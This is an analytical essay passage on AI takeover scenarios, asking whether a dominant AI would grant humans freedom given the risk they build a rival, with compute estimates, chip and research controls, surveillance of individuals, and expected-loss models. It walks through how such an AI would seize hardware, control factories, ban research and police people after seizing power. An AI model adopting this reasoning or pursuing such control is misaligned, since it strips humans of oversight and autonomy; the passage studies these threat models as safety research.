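Colonial history also includes alliances between Indigenous peoples and colonizers. Most of the soldiers who took the Aztec capital with Hernán Cortés in 1521 came from Indigenous peoples, above all the Tlaxcalans, who wanted to defeat an old enemy. They won, and then lived under Spanish rule for three centuries. A human alliance with a rival AI might likewise change the ruler without returning power to humans, though this would still be a serious loss for the dominant AI.

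This danger depends more on the AIs than on humans. A single dominant AI with reliable copies would have no internal faction for people to join, but a loose coalition might have several. Giving humans territory could provide a discontented member with a place to prepare to rebel. Keeping humans powerless would remove that opportunity, but the member would still have its own resources and reasons to do so. People would also have much to fear from such a conflict. Christiano thought war between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, since each side might need to develop quickly or seize resources from humans to win.

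### How much hardware a human project would need

If humans had no AI ally, they would have to train a system themselves. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that training most of the company's Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which gives some idea of the hardware required today. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this total includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Nesov replied there that the largest models probably used more, and guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ for one of them.

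The amount of compute (number of operations) needed to reach a given capability has been falling. To estimate how fast, Ho and colleagues first compared models within families that shared training methods but differed in compute, which showed how much capability extra compute normally adds. They then measured how much more capable new models were than their compute alone would predict, and treated the difference as algorithmic progress. Their central estimate is that the compute required falls about sixfold each year.

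If that rate continued for five years, the requirement would fall by a factor of 6⁵, or 7,776. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would then take about 1.3 × 10²². One processor sustaining 10¹⁴ operations a second could finish the training in about four years, and a thousand working together without losses could do it in a day and a half. A project of that size would be much easier to hide than one of today's large data centres.

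The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had suitable data for only three families of models, and the annual gains that fitted those families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. When they looked at models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to ninefold. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) suggests about 4.5-fold, counting improvements on practical tasks such as software engineering.

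A more basic problem is that Ho and colleagues assume the same rate of progress at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by removing or changing individual improvements in small language models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, the improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that other known improvements contributed less than another tenfold gain.

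Much of the remaining progress came from methods whose benefits grow with the amount of compute used. The most important was the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the design behind modern language models. In the experiments, transformers were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching a fairly easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolated to the scale of large training runs in 2017, the advantage was about 77-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large computers more than those with smaller ones.

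Forethought applies these results to a world in which training runs stay at 10¹⁸ operations. In that world, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months between 2017 and 2025, compared with every 7 months when compute was growing. Nearly all of that slower progress would have come from the transformer. The table shows what different doubling times would mean for a human project after five years, starting from 10²⁶ operations.

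| Estimate | Annual gain | Operations required after five years | One processor at 10¹⁴ operations a second | 1,000 processors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Forethought, fixed small scale | 1.9-fold | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 years | 1.3 years |
| *What's going on with AI progress and trends* | 4.5-fold | 5.4 × 10²² | 17 years | 6 days |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 1.3 × 10²² | 4 years | 1.5 days |
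| Ho and colleagues, most efficient algorithms | 9-fold | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 6 months | 5 hours |

A lone researcher with one processor would succeed only at the faster rates in the table. A group with a thousand processors could finish within about sixteen months even at the slowest rate, so uncertainty about the rate matters less for a moderately well-equipped group than for an individual.

All four rows assume that someone keeps finding better algorithms and that the rival's builders learn about them. After a takeover, the dominant AI might do nearly all the research and publish none of it. Humans would then have to make the discoveries themselves, which also takes computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in two leading models and found that the compute used to develop the more demanding ones had doubled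 each year. Barnett nevertheless doubted that limits on compute would be enough by themselves to prevent such discoveries, so people with modest hardware might still make some progress.

Losing AI's help would slow them further. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering work at AI companies about 1.6 times as fast, but sped up overall progress by only 15 to 20 percent. AI now does more of the research than it did when that estimate appeared, so losing it would probably slow people more.

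Most importantly, the calculation concerns models like those of 2026, and nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would require. A 2026 model running on hidden hardware could not compete with a dominant AI. It could help its owners do research, but they would also need hardware to run many copies of it and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues identify both needs as possible bottlenecks. A small group could therefore have enough processors to train the model but far too few to develop it into a rival.

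Time could make up for some of these disadvantages. If efficiency kept doubling every 13 months, the requirement would fall as far in about 14 years as it would in five years at the sixfold rate. A dominant AI planning for the distant future would gain little from that delay. The AI would be much more secure if progress at small scales stopped altogether, or if a superintelligence always required more hardware than people could hide.

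## What it would take to stop humans from building a rival

A dominant AI could take away people's hardware, control the factories that make it, forbid certain research, or watch the people able to do that research. It would not have to rely on a superintelligence needing more hardware than people can hide. Premise 3 is that none of these safeguards would both take few of the AI's resources and be compatible with human freedom. A safeguard would also have to keep working for as long as humans exist.

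Researchers' proposals for how governments could prevent superintelligence give an idea of how much anyone would have to restrict. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would not build superintelligence, and would stop everyone else from building it, until they could do so safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, want to protect humanity from AI, whereas a dominant AI would be protecting itself from humanity. The practical task is much the same, because billions of people have to keep modern technology without any of them building a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, and no government has tried to enforce them.

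### Destroying industry or seizing chips

The crudest measure short of killing people outright is to destroy their technology, as one reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested. This would stop every kind of rival, including enhanced humans and uploads. It would also kill most people, since they depend on supply chains for food and medicine. A lenient AI could feed the survivors itself, but they would then depend on it.

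Even this would not end the danger permanently. The survivors would know that computers and superintelligence are possible, and some books would probably outlast the factories. Their descendants could rebuild over the following centuries, so the AI would still have to monitor them and either stop their work or destroy it again.

Seizing AI chips would do far less harm. Scher and colleagues assess this option by breakout time, the time a group needs to build a superintelligence once it starts trying. A country that still had its chips might break the agreement and succeed before others could react. If the coalition had dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, the country might need a decade or more to replace them, and it would struggle to build chip factories unnoticed. Scher and colleagues still chose to let the chips remain, because they think inspectors can track them and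 because current AI is useful. A dominant AI might choose differently, since it would lose little if people had no AI of their own.

People would keep most of their other technology if the AI took only specialised AI chips. According to the draft, these are easy to tell apart from phone chips today because they have a lot of very fast memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices. However, no sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and people can train small models on ordinary computers. Seizing specialised chips would therefore block large projects but not small ones.

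### Controlling the supply of hardware

An AI could control chip production to keep people from replacing seized chips. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes a machine needed to manufacture those processors. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could watch such a concentrated industry fairly easily, although China is developing its own supply chain.

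Under the agreement, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inspectors would count a broken chip as working until they had certified its destruction, and the coalition could cap annual chip production to keep any country from stockpiling. A dominant AI could simplify this by running the factories itself. If it supplied what people needed, they would notice little from day to day, but they would depend on it for the processors in their hospitals, banks and power grids. They would also have to accept a ban on building advanced chip factories of their own.

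Chips that already exist are harder to control. Under the draft, anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it at a declared site open to inspection. The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to find and register all clusters above that limit, and would then update the register every 90 days. They would also have to give at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.

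The permitted cluster size is based on the agreement's limits on training. The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the developers were using only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. With 16 H100s at a realistic but optimistic rate, a developer would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Owners of unregistered hardware could therefore do small experiments easily, but reaching the banned level would be impractical.

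These limits are strict enough that the ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and was near the state of the art in August 2025. The limit is this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

They would have had trouble enforcing a much smaller limit on clusters. They expect inspectors to find data centres with 100,000 chips easily, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A superintelligence would presumably be better at finding clusters, but small ones would be harder for it to find too.

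A more precise approach is to let people own powerful chips but limit what the chips can do. With the methods of 2025, training an AI requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so chips with only slow connections could run existing models but could not train large new ones. The agreement also allows for controls inside the chips, including a remote off switch. Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop controls that a competent government could not defeat. A superintelligence that designed the chips itself could probably develop such controls much sooner.

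Hardware with built-in limits would barely disrupt ordinary life. People could still use AI to diagnose illness, design materials or drive cars. But the limits would apply only to hardware that the dominant AI had made or altered, so the AI would also have to stop people from making their own.

People could use a permitted AI to help them invent a forbidden one, which is a bigger difficulty. The draft mostly does not restrict running finished models, because those available in August 2025 did not clearly seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. It adds that inspectors can much more easily verify that nobody is training a new AI than that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. After a takeover, people might well have models that could do a great deal of AI research. The dominant AI would then have to take those models away, make them refuse such work, or check what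 people were using them for. Checking would be the most intrusive option because it would mean reading people's work.

### Why limits on compute have to tighten

A limit on training compute is a substitute for a limit on capability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict an AI's capabilities before training it, whereas inspectors can count the operations used in training. A compute limit becomes a less accurate substitute as algorithms improve, because developers can train a more capable model with the same number of operations.

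If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *r* each year, a compute limit that starts at *L*₀ must fall to *L*₀/*r*ᵗ after *t* years to keep blocking the same systems. The drafters take *r* to be about 3. The table applies this rate to their ban on large training runs and to the largest cluster that people could keep without inspection.

| Years after the limits are set | Equivalent limit on training (operations) | Equivalent limit on clusters (H100s) |
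|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |

In about two and a half years, a single chip will be able to do what the permitted cluster can do now. At the slower rate that Forethought estimated for small training runs, about 1.9-fold a year, this would take a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps, so a limit that seemed safe could suddenly become too loose. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

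If the limits kept tightening, they would eventually cover computers in people's homes. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor all of those, and consider monitoring them morally undesirable in any case. A dominant AI probably could, but a lenient one might share the moral objection.

The dominant AI would have studied superintelligence from the inside, so it might know roughly how little hardware one requires. Human regulators have to guess, and the drafters guess low for safety. If the true minimum were far above anything a household or small company could own, the AI could set a permanent limit just below it and let people research whatever they liked. If someone could build a serious rival on a laptop, limiting hardware would protect the AI only if it also took away ordinary computers.

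### Restricting research

An AI could keep its hardware limits fixed if it stopped people from finding better algorithms. Scher and colleagues reluctantly include research limits in their agreement for this reason, though they say that restricting research is normally a mistake. They would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduces the compute it needs. They would also restrict methods for training AI outside monitored sites, better AI chips, and advances in manufacturing them. The agreement also forbids countries to fund, teach or publish prohibited research, so they could not get around a ban by paying for the work elsewhere.

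Most science would continue. The agreement encourages research on specific uses of AI, including drug discovery, climate modelling and robots built for particular tasks. The drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the work they want to stop. Officials would interview some of these people and track where they worked, and auditors would work inside organisations whose projects were hard to tell apart from forbidden ones.

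Governments have restricted knowledge before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about building nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen had discovered it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. A dominant AI could copy the second, gentler method at almost no expense to itself, for instance by offering AI researchers excellent laboratories in other fields.

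Over a long time, a research ban might become easier to enforce. If nobody taught the subject, the people who knew how to build advanced AI would eventually die, and anyone who tried later would start with much less knowledge. But the ban would also have to cover more subjects than it does in the draft. The draft leaves room to restrict other routes to superintelligence, such as AI modelled on the brain and connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. A dominant AI that also saw uploads and enhanced humans as threats would have reason to restrict parts of neuroscience and genetics. Those fields produce treatments for disease, so the restrictions would affect people outside AI research, although the AI could provide the treatments itself.

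The history of nuclear weapons gives some idea of how well such bans work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and experts generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states low. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues don't consider that record good enough for superintelligence, which they think nobody can be allowed to build even once. A dominant AI might think the same about a serious rival. But it would face weaker opponents than the nuclear inspectors did, since no human government would have an army able to keep it out.

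### Watching individuals

Controls on factories and laboratories work best when a dangerous project needs an organisation. If a few people with ordinary equipment could complete it, the controls would have to reach individuals. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom's 2019 paper about technology in general, considers that problem. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn might contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

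In one example, Bostrom imagines a world where physics lets anyone make a nuclear bomb from everyday materials. Millions of people could destroy a city, and a few of them would want to. Ordinary police mostly catch criminals after a crime, which would be too late. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make devastation of this kind extremely likely unless civilisation gets much better at preventing it. He considers this an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

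Much of the remedy would be preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop them before they act. In the most extreme version, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings and flags anything suspicious to an officer, who looks at the feed and decides whether to intervene. Bostrom uses this to illustrate what a vulnerable world might require and does not recommend that governments build it now.

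The most obvious objection is that a government could use the same system to crush its opponents. Bostrom accepts that building it would create a risk of totalitarian rule even if the builders meant well. This objection matters less after a takeover, because the dominant AI could already crush anyone. The surveillance would still make people's lives worse, and whether they could be autonomous under it is a separate question.

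Critics can also object that people would certainly lose their privacy to guard against a black ball that might not exist. A dominant AI would have less reason to doubt the danger, since it would know humans had already built one superintelligence. Others would prefer to make society more resilient, for example by fixing weaknesses in software and preparing for engineered diseases. Scher and colleagues doubt that humans could rely on this, because attackers might exploit a new technology before defenders had adapted. A dominant AI would be better able to defend itself, since it would understand the technology before the people attacking it did.

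The policing Bostrom describes is directed mainly at acts that almost everyone opposes, such as blowing up cities. But many people might want someone to build a rival that could free them from the dominant AI. The AI could then expect fewer tip-offs from neighbours and colleagues, and some people would protect those it was looking for. The MIRI draft also relies on such help, both from whistleblowers and from researchers who want to obey the law and keep the respect of their peers. A dominant AI would lack much of that help, so it would need better monitoring than a popular agreement would.

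### Whether an AI could afford the police

In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, a reply to Soares proposed assigning several superintelligent police to each person. The reply was mostly about resources, and estimated that maintaining the police would take less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

A rough calculation supports the reply. A human body uses about 100 watts. If the police assigned to each person also used 100 watts in total, policing eight billion people would take about 8 × 10¹¹ watts, or two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Nobody knows how much power a superintelligent guard would require, but the AI would have plenty to spare. A trillionth of the Sun's output would provide 48 kilowatts to police each person, and a billionth would provide 48 megawatts, enough for a fair-sized data centre.

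The police would be a much larger burden before the AI had expanded into space. Humanity currently uses about 20 trillion watts. With only that supply, the AI would need 4 percent of it to run police that used 100 watts per person, and it could not run police that used 48 kilowatts per person. During this transition period, when a rival would also be most dangerous, the AI would probably have to rely on measures that use less energy, such as seizing chips.

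Police that also ran the human habitat would replace some machines the AI would need there anyway. Redwood Research expects that keeping people alive would take very few resources, and an AI willing to commit those could probably commit about as many again to watching them. As far as resources are concerned, the reply is convincing for an AI that has finished expanding into the solar system.

### Whether the police would stay reliable

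Soares worried mainly that monitoring might fail, and showing that it would use little energy does not address that worry. The reply addresses it briefly by describing the police as copies of the "impregnable" AI and robots found everywhere else in the AI's society. People could not defeat guards that really were impregnable, but whether they would be is the point in dispute. The AI would have to be confident that its guards would make no serious mistake for as long as there were people to guard.

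Small risks add up over long periods. If the chance that monitoring fails in any one year is *p*, and this chance stays the same, the probability of at least one failure in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ

If the chance of failure is one in a million each year, the total chance is about 0.1 percent over a thousand years and 63 percent over a million. If humans lived for a billion years and the AI wanted the total risk to stay below one in a billion, the average annual chance of failure would have to be below one in 10¹⁸. Nobody has experience building a system that reliable, and it is hard to see how even a superintelligence could test one.

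The total would be much smaller if the annual risk kept falling. If it started at one in a million and halved every century, the total risk over the whole future would be only about one in 5,000. The risk might fall because the AI would learn from each attempt and improve its methods. The AI might also reach the limits of technology, after which humans could no longer surprise it with a new discovery. But people could become harder to guard over the same period, especially if the AI let them become more intelligent or settle other star systems.

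Several layers of protection would also help. Someone building a rival would need hardware, knowledge and time to work, and the AI could watch for each separately. If each of three checks missed one project in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one project in a billion would get past all three. But if the same AI had designed every check, their mistakes would probably be related, since one misunderstanding could affect them all. The AI could reduce this problem by using guards with different designs, but it would then have to make sure each design shared its values.

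The guards might become a danger to the dominant AI. Several superintelligent police for each of eight billion people would be tens of billions of very capable minds, many in close contact with humans. If some of them sympathised with the people they guarded, they would make far better allies than any AI that humans could build alone. The dominant AI would face a similar risk from every other system it ran, so this counts against monitoring only if guarding people makes disloyalty more likely.

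If the AI's monitoring missed a project, the AI would not necessarily lose everything. The people involved would still have to build the rival, and the AI would have a chance to find and defeat it while it was weak. The AI would care most about the residual risk, which is the chance that a rival succeeds despite all the AI's precautions. On an Earth surrounded by the AI's machines, this risk could be much lower than the chance that its police overlooked a project. Distant settlements would be riskier, so the AI would need to send reliable guards with every group of settlers.

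None of this quantifies the remaining risk that humans build a rival. An AI willing to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance over the whole future might well achieve that, but one that insisted on one in a trillion would have to rely on assumptions about its own reliability that it could never fully check.

### Less intrusion than human inspectors would need

Human plans to prevent superintelligence are intrusive partly because the people carrying them out do not trust one another. The MIRI draft requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve medium-sized training runs because each country would suspect the other of cheating. Inspectors would see trade secrets and military information, so Scher and colleagues include rules about who may see the data and how to prevent copying. A single dominant AI could do without much of this. It could use software that checked a computer, reported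 only violations and deleted the rest, although people would have no way to confirm that the software worked this way.

The AI could also allow a shorter breakout time. The draft suggests inspection teams should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of leaving an international airport. If they found a violation, governments would have to agree on a response, which might begin with diplomacy and sanctions. A dominant AI with machines nearby could act within seconds, so it could let people come closer to building something dangerous before it had to intervene, and leave more activities unrestricted.

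In other respects, the AI's task would be harder. Scher and colleagues want their restrictions to end when researchers have solved the alignment problem and governments have dealt with other dangers, such as the misuse of AI. A dominant AI could not lift its restrictions for that reason, because a superintelligence that reliably served human goals would be the kind of rival it would want to prevent. Progress in alignment would give it more reason to keep them, so it would have to plan for restrictions that might never end.

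People already live with inspections that most of them never notice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. If a serious rival needed a large data centre, the AI could probably protect itself with similar restrictions. It could make all advanced chips, inspect the places that used many of them, and ban a few kinds of research. Most people could live, work and govern themselves much as before, and premise 3 would be false for an AI willing to accept a small remaining risk.

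The premise is much stronger if a few people could build a serious rival with equipment found in an ordinary home. Monitoring large sites would then help little, and the AI would have to restrict ordinary computers or watch people in private. It would be able to do either, but people would be considerably less free. A lenient AI would have to decide whether their remaining freedom was worth the risk that its police would someday miss a rival.

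## How much leniency it would take to accept the risk

Whether a lenient AI accepts that risk depends on how much it values human freedom compared with everything else it has. Premise 4 is that the expected loss to a rival outweighs that value. Nobody can measure either quantity, but several people have guessed how much an AI would have to care about humans to keep them alive. Those guesses are a starting point for estimating how much it would have to care to let humans be free.

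### Estimates of what it takes to spare people

In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that sparing people would take at most about a billionth of an AI's resources, and that using less than a trillionth could reduce the chance of people causing serious trouble to below one in a billion. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or even on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

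Greenblatt's estimates for Redwood Research are similar, but fall to about a trillionth if the AI keeps people alive only as uploads. Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and perhaps a 30 percent chance that it has a large one, meaning more than a thousandth. If the 85 percent includes the 30 percent, the AI would have a motive smaller than a thousandth in about 55 percent of takeovers.

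A tiny motive to spare people could prevent extinction from industrial expansion, which Greenblatt gives a 15 percent chance, because the AI would give up only a few resources. It would do much less to prevent killing that helped the AI gain or keep power, because sparing people would then risk far more than a billionth of what the AI wanted. Greenblatt gives a 5 percent chance of extinction from the takeover itself, assuming that industry had not already killed everyone. Letting people build a rival would put the AI's power at risk in the same way.

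In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die if a takeover happens, compared with Greenblatt's estimate of half. Including futures without a takeover, Levin gives a 29 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or keeps only a tiny fraction of humanity in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent.

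Levin's main reason is that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would resist desperately, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them. For industry to kill billions while the rest survived, the AI would need a "Goldilocks-level" preference for human life, strong enough for it to choose a nonlethal way of taking power, which would probably take more resources, but too weak for it to care about killing billions by accident. Levin also compares the outcomes to airliner accidents. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. The analogy shows that partial disasters can be rare, but not that they would be rare after a takeover.

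All these figures are judgements. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort, Levin calls the subject highly speculative, and Christiano admitted he had not thought about it much. The figures also concern human survival, and an AI could value human life highly but care almost nothing for human freedom.

### Comparing freedom with the risk

The comparison is easier to see with a few symbols. Each is either a probability or a fraction of the dominant AI's holdings.

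- *v* is the value the AI places on human freedom. If *v* is 0.001, the AI would give up a thousandth of its holdings to make people free.
- *L* is the share of its holdings that a successful rival would take.
- *p* is the chance that free people build a successful rival if nobody watches them.
- *q* is the same chance if the AI monitors them.
- *m* is the share of its holdings that the AI spends on monitoring.

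The probabilities cover the whole future. The size of *p* depends on whether people could catch up or hide for long enough, while *q* and *m* depend on how well the AI can control hardware, research and individuals.

If the AI leaves people free and unwatched, it expects to lose *pL*. It prefers this to giving them no freedom when

*v* > *pL*

If it frees them but monitors them, it pays for the monitoring and still faces the residual risk. It prefers this to giving them no freedom when

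*v* > *m* + *qL*

People would probably be less free under supervision, so the AI might value supervised freedom less than unwatched freedom. If it can choose either, it will leave people unwatched only when the extra value of being unwatched is greater than

(*p* − *q*)*L* − *m*

These conditions are based on the assumption that people without freedom are harmless. In practice, the AI would have to guard captives too, and they might still escape and build a rival AI. Only the risk and monitoring that freedom adds should therefore count against it, which makes freedom slightly easier to accept. The difference is small if captives are much less dangerous than free people.

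### An example with numbers

Suppose the AI values human freedom at a billionth of its holdings, so *v* is 10⁻⁹. That is about what it might have to give up to keep people alive. Suppose also that a rival would take half of what the AI has, and that free, unwatched people have a one-in-10,000 chance of building one. The expected loss is then 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the AI's holdings, which is 50,000 times the value it places on freedom. The AI would refuse to free people unless the chance of a rival was below one in 500 million.

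Monitoring would make the risk acceptable to the AI. Suppose it takes a trillionth of the AI's holdings and reduces the chance of a rival to one in a billion, roughly in line with Christiano's guesses. The total expected loss is then 10⁻¹² + (10⁻⁹ × 0.5), or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is half the value the AI places on freedom.

In this example, monitoring accounts for only 0.2 percent of the AI's total expected loss, and the rest comes from the remaining risk of a rival. The AI would therefore gain by devoting a hundred times as many resources to monitoring if this made a rival ten times less likely. It would have little reason to stop at light supervision unless it also cared about how intrusive the supervision was.

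The result is also sensitive to *q*. Christiano's one-in-a-billion figure covered any serious trouble from humanity, and he did not say how much freedom people would have. If supervised people who ran their own affairs had a one-in-100-million chance of building a rival, the expected loss would be five times the value of their freedom, and the AI would again refuse.

The table shows how the answer changes with *v* if the other numbers stay the same. It assumes for now that supervision does not make freedom less valuable.

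| Value placed on freedom (*v*) | Highest acceptable chance of a rival without monitoring | Unwatched freedom at *p* = 10⁻⁴ | Supervised freedom at *q* = 10⁻⁹ |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 1 in 500 billion | Refuses | Refuses |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 500 million | Refuses | Accepts |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 500,000 | Refuses | Accepts |
| 10⁻³ | 1 in 500 | Accepts | Accepts |

Christiano believes that humans would collectively devote well over a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weaker creatures. An AI that valued human freedom at a millionth of its resources could easily keep people alive, but in this example it would still watch them.

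If *v* were a thousandth, which is Greenblatt's threshold for a large motive, the AI would prefer unwatched freedom to no freedom as long as *p* was below 0.002. It might still choose to supervise people, because that would reduce its expected loss by about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or a twentieth of *v*. It would supervise them if they kept 99 percent of the value of freedom under supervision, but leave them unwatched if they kept only 90 percent.

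An AI with a smaller *v* might react to intrusive supervision in the opposite way. At *v* = 10⁻⁹, if supervision destroyed half the value of freedom, supervised freedom would be worth 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the AI would lose slightly more, 5.01 × 10⁻¹⁰, by granting it. The AI would also lose more than it gained by leaving people unsupervised, so it would give them no freedom.

One reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* expected slightly more generous AIs to share power, but in this example a little more generosity would lead only to supervised freedom. The AI would have to value freedom more than 50,000 times as much before it left people unwatched. An AI therefore wouldn't need finely tuned preferences to spare people but never leave them unwatched, so Levin's Goldilocks objection has much less force here. The range of such preferences is wide, but that doesn't show that an AI's values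 would probably fall within it, since an AI might care about people a great deal or not at all.

### Whether an AI would act on a very small value

The AI needs some reason to help people, even when it would lose almost nothing by helping. If Yudkowsky is right that a superintelligence would not even leave the Earth its sunlight, *v* might be zero, and then the AI would not help however little a safeguard required of it.

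An AI might also care slightly about people and never act on it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations almost never pursue extremely small priorities well, even ones that need few resources, when these differ from the rest of their work. An AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better at this. Freeing people would probably take more attention than keeping them alive, because the AI would have to continually decide what they could safely do.

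Competition between AIs could also eliminate any slight concern they have for people. One participant in an online discussion argued that this concern might disappear over many generations, because AIs better at seizing resources would multiply fastest. Greenblatt replied that an AI that cared about people could be just as competitive by putting its own power first for as long as it had to. This is a good answer about human survival, because the AI could protect people with few resources in the meantime. But it also implies that the AI would not free them until it no longer feared its competitors.

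Levin doubts that a rogue superintelligence would weigh costs so carefully. Levin observes that when present AI systems defy people, they are usually hallucinating or have adopted a malicious character. If a system like that took power, knowing its values and the risk of a rival would not be enough to predict what it did. This doubt is reasonable for an AI that has only just taken over, but one that kept control of a galaxy for millions of years would probably have to become more consistent.

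Impatience could make an AI less willing to spare people but more willing to leave them free if it did. An AI too impatient to delay its expansion by a month to spare people would also care less about a rival in the distant future. If each month's delay made an outcome worth a millionth less to it, a loss a million years away would count about 160,000 times less than the same loss today. An impatient AI that did spare people might therefore accept a risk of rebellion that a patient AI would not, if most of the danger lay very far ahead.

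### Autonomy as a right

An AI might treat human autonomy as a right rather than as one value to weigh against others. Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* discusses forms of niceness that involve respecting other agents' boundaries and following liberal norms, as well as giving weight to how things turn out for them. Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a similar possibility, in which a superintelligence has non-coercion among its aims and people keep some autonomy because they already exist, even if the AI could create something it likes better. Nesov adds that humans obey the laws of physics exactly without having their will coerced.

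An AI that respected such a right would not watch people merely because supervision had a better expected outcome. It might still forbid them to build a rival AI, much as liberal states let people live largely as they choose but do not let them raise private armies. The AI could regard this ban as self-defence. It would then have a reason to enforce the ban as gently as it could, perhaps by inspecting chip factories instead of watching everyone.

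The right could also have a limit. The AI might respect human autonomy until its expected loss reached, say, a thousandth of its holdings. If a rival would take half of those holdings, the AI would tolerate up to a one in 500 chance of that happening. An AI that instead valued human freedom at a thousandth of its holdings would tolerate the same risk, but it would switch to supervision even below that limit if supervision gave a better balance of value and risk.

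This kind of leniency is hard to reconcile with seizing power without consent, which is itself a grave violation of human autonomy. An AI that always respected autonomy would not have done it. A dominant AI that holds this principle must therefore have adopted it later, inherited its position from another AI, or made an exception for the takeover. In the last case, it could make another exception to keep power.

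### An AI that is easily satisfied

The calculation also assumes that losing half its holdings is half as bad for the AI as losing everything. That would be wrong for an AI that wanted only a limited amount. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a Forethought paper, recommends training AIs to get less and less from each additional unit of resources. Its suggested formula for the value of resources *w* is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−α*w*)

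The value cannot exceed 1, and a larger α means the AI is satisfied with less. In the paper's main example, *w* is in dollars and α is 0.01. An AI with these preferences would rather have a 51 percent chance of $394 than a 50 percent chance of the whole universe.

If such an AI had $10,000 and a rival took half, its satisfaction would fall by only about 2 × 10⁻²². If the rival left it $2,000, the loss would be about two billionths, and if the rival left it $100, the loss would be 37 percent. If the rival took everything, the AI would lose practically all its satisfaction.

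A satiable AI would therefore hardly mind losing a large share of its holdings, but losing everything would be a disaster. With *p* at one in 10,000 and *v* at 10⁻⁹, the AI could accept the risk of freeing people if any rival would leave it $2,000. If the rival would take everything, the expected loss would be about 100,000 times *v*. *Risk-Averse AIs* observes that such an AI cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing one. A dominant AI could therefore keep a small reserve far from any human settlement and return the rest. But it would have to be confident that a rival strong enough to take most of a galaxy could not find or reach the reserve.

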